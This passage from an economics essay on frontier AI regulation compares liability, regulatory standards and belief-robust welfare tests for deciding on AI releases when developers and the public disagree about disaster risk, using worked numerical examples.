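Suppose half of all systems would do $2 billion of expected harm without precautions and half would do $8 billion. The average is $5 billion, as in the running example, and precautions work the same way. Only the developer can tell the two kinds apart. Ideally, developers would spend $0.69 billion on precautions for the safer kind and $2.08 billion for the more dangerous kind. The regulator knows only the average, so it requires $1.61 billion for both. The table assumes that every system is worth releasing and that developers can pay any damages.

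| Who decides on care | Average loss per system, compared with the ideal |
|---|---|
| Developer under strict liability, θ = 1 | $0 |
| Developer under strict liability, θ = 0.5 | $307 million |
| Regulator, with one standard of $1.61 billion | $223 million |
| Strict liability, θ = 0.5, plus a minimum standard of $0.69 billion | $153 million |

The regulator does better than the developer once θ falls below about 0.55, even though it knows less about each system. At θ = 0.5, combining a minimum standard with liability works better still. Without the standard, the developer would mistakenly spend nothing on the safer kind of system. Liability makes the developer spend $1.39 billion on the more dangerous kind, which is too little but well above the minimum.

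Shavell also finds that it is often best to combine liability with a regulatory standard, set lower than it would be without liability. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the harm that is too technical to explain easily to the parties. The case for regulation then grows stronger the more the parties underestimate the harm. However, in the numerical version, where they expect about 85% of the true harm on average, a standard alone still does worse than liability alone, and liability with a standard does best. Mild optimism is therefore a reason to supplement the developer's judgment with a standard, and only a larger error justifies replacing that judgment.

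### What a wrong estimate costs

Let *m* be anyone's estimate of the accident probability divided by the true probability. For a developer, *m* is the belief ratio, but the estimate could equally come from a regulator or insurer. In the running example, someone who acts on this estimate chooses care of ln(5*m*) billion dollars. The true expected harm that remains is 1/*m* billion, so the total cost is

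ln 5 + ln *m* + 1/*m*.

With an accurate estimate, the total would be ln 5 + 1. The cost of the mistake, in billions of dollars, is therefore

ln *m* + 1/*m* − 1.

The formula holds when *m* exceeds 0.2. Below that, the estimate is too low to prompt any care, and the loss stays at $2.39 billion.

An estimate of half the true risk costs $0.31 billion, while an estimate of twice the true risk costs $0.19 billion. An estimate of a third of the true risk costs $0.90 billion, and one of three times the true risk costs $0.43 billion. Overestimating the risk wastes money on precautions, but those precautions still prevent some harm.

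The formula also allows a comparison between an outsider whose estimates vary a lot and a developer whose estimates are always too low. Suppose the outsider is as likely to guess too high as too low, and the logarithm of *m* is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The average loss is then about

*e*^(σ²/2) − 1.

When σ is 0.73, about two-thirds of the outsider's estimates fall within a factor of 2.1 of the truth, and the average loss is $310 million, the same as when a developer always estimates the risk at half its true value. But the outsider's errors are easier to reduce. Averaging the estimates of five such outsiders on a logarithmic scale would cut the loss to about $55 million if their errors were independent. Averaging estimates from five of the developer's own teams would reduce the loss much less if the teams shared the same optimism.

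These results support a modest lean towards caution. An assessor who thought the true risk was equally likely to be 0.5% or 2% should choose the level of care suited to a risk of 1.25%, the average of the two, rather than 1%, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Using 1.25% instead of 1% would raise spending on care from $1.61 billion to $1.83 billion and reduce the expected total cost by $27 million.

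They don't show that an overestimate is always the safer mistake, because the formula covers only care. As with an approver's errors, a large enough overestimate stops the useful $4 billion system, while an underestimate can let the harmful $2 billion system through.

The result also depends on how well precautions work. In the running example, each extra $1 billion spent on precautions divides the risk by the same factor. If instead the risk halves whenever spending doubles, halving the risk estimate costs exactly as much as doubling it. If doubling the spending cuts the risk by only 29%, overestimating is worse. In that case, when the ideal spending is $1 billion, doubling the estimate costs $0.17 billion and halving it costs $0.15 billion. Nobody knows which of these relationships best describes AI safeguards.

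Averaging the possible probabilities is right for any of these curves, as long as the assessor is uncertain only about the overall level of risk. But the average depends heavily on the highest figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, averaging the worried experts' 20% with the sceptics' 0.12% gives about 10%, and it would still give 10% if the sceptics had said zero. Someone also has to decide how much weight each group gets, and even equal weighting is a judgment about who is credible.

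### One release and two reasonable estimates

Sometimes the evidence is too thin to show that anyone is mistaken. Suppose a developer wants to release a system worth $2 billion after spending $1.61 billion on precautions, which leaves a gain of $0.39 billion before counting any harm. The developer puts the remaining chance of a $500 billion disaster at 0.02%, so it expects $0.1 billion of harm. The public puts the chance at 0.2% and expects $1 billion. The release therefore produces a net gain of $0.29 billion by the developer's estimate and a net loss of $0.61 billion by the public's. (Developers are not always the less worried side, as the surveys discussed earlier show.)

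Economists have proposed ways to judge such a case without deciding who is right. Franzoni lets each side keep its own belief and looks for terms that both would accept. If the developer must pay for all the damage and can afford to, the public expects no loss. The developer expects to pay $0.1 billion in damages and still gain from the release, so both sides can accept it.

The result changes if a disaster would leave the developer bankrupt or the victims dead. If nobody could collect any damages, the public would expect to lose $1 billion. The developer would have to offer that much in advance to win the public's agreement, but it would gain only $0.39 billion from the release, so the two sides could not reach a deal. For both to accept, the developer would have to be able to pay about $339 billion of the $500 billion. In the worst catastrophes, a test based on both sides' beliefs therefore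 counts the harm at the public's estimate, because the public would bear all of it.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who bet $100 on whether a pillow contained natural down. Joe was 90% sure that it did, and Bob was 90% sure that it didn't. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to make $35, but together they were certain to lose $50. An observer could see that the bet was wasteful without knowing what was in the pillow.

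Brunnermeier and colleagues propose a general test. A policy is better than the alternative if it increases total welfare under every reasonable belief, and worse if it reduces total welfare under every reasonable belief. The reasonable beliefs include each party's own and every weighted average of them.

This test gives no answer for the release, which is beneficial if the chance of disaster is below about 0.078% and harmful if it is higher, because the developer's and the public's estimates are both assumed to be reasonable. The test would give an answer only if the system were worth less than $1.71 billion, in which case release would be harmful under every reasonable belief, or more than $2.61 billion, in which case it would be beneficial under all of them.

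When a release looks beneficial under some reasonable beliefs and harmful under others, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the government not to intervene, so the developer would go ahead. An approval rule that required the release to look beneficial under every reasonable belief would make the developer wait. Testing a release against every reasonable belief doesn't show which default is right, and the wider the disagreement, the more cases depend on the default.

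The test works much better if developers are optimistic only about themselves. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of drivers who know the average accident rate but think accidents happen to other people. Because they agree on the average, the test can support a seat-belt law even though each driver thinks it unnecessary.

Suppose five developers each want to release a system like this one. All agree that the average chance of disaster is 0.2%, but each puts its own at 0.02%. However the risk is divided among them, the agreed average implies $5 billion of expected harm from the five releases. Before counting that harm, the releases would yield only $1.95 billion, so the expected net loss is about $3.05 billion. A government could therefore stop them without deciding which developer was wrong about its own risk.

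The test misses errors that both sides share, such as a danger that neither the developer nor the public has thought of. It also requires somebody to decide which beliefs are reasonable. If the government counted even one estimate of 20% as reasonable, implying $100 billion of expected harm, almost no release could pass. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that a planner might add or exclude beliefs when it has good evidence, but an AI regulator would often lack that evidence. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies how a planner should choose among conflicting beliefs when it worries that they are all distorted.

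### The standing of those exposed

Joe and Bob both agreed to their bet, but most of the risk from AI falls on "third parties who have no choice in the matter", as Weil (2024) puts it in *The limits of liability*. People may act on their own estimate when they risk only themselves, but that doesn't entitle them to impose the risk on others. The public's estimate therefore has a claim to count, even if the public is no better at forecasting than developers are.

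Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest instead that we should judge harm to others by the beliefs of the person who causes it. That makes sense in the pillow example, because each man expected the other to lose more than he himself would gain. It is harder to defend for an AI developer, because the less danger the developer saw, the freer it would be to expose others to it.

If only the public's estimate counted, the government would refuse the release, because the expected loss of $1 billion exceeds the $0.39 billion gain. The government could compromise by taking a weighted average of the two probabilities. It would then refuse the release if the public's estimate had more than about a third of the weight. A firm promise of full damages might make the release acceptable to those exposed, but they would have to agree to it first. Even then, money might not adequately compensate them for a high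 risk of death.

The public doesn't hold a single estimate, however. Franzoni suggests setting the standard of care by the average belief of potential victims. Suppose 99% of people put the chance of disaster at 0.02%, like the developer, and 1% put it at 20%. The average is 0.22%, high enough to stop the release, although almost everyone thinks it should go ahead. Using the median, 0.02%, would allow the release but give the minority's estimate no weight.

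Giving weight to the public's estimate would not always lead to more caution. Franzoni cites research by Paul Slovic showing that laypeople tend to be more worried than experts about nuclear power and biotechnology but less worried about surgery, lawn mowers and swimming. If the public were less worried about an AI system than its developer was, counting the public's estimate would weaken the case for precautions.

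Refusing to allow a release can also harm people who never agreed to that decision. The running example leaves this out by assuming that only the developer gains. If the system would also bring $1 billion of benefits to patients who pay nothing for it, the release would produce a net gain even by the public's estimate of the risk. Those patients would bear the consequences if the government were too cautious, much as bystanders do if the developer is too optimistic.

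Few people have a considered view on whether the chance of disaster is 0.02% or 0.2%, so asking them would be an odd way to settle it. They may have a stronger claim to help choose who makes the estimate, just as a patient can choose a doctor without knowing medicine. People exposed to the risks of frontier AI could reasonably prefer what Ramakrishnan calls "credibly neutral third-party experts" to an expert the developer hired, even if the developer's expert knew the system better.
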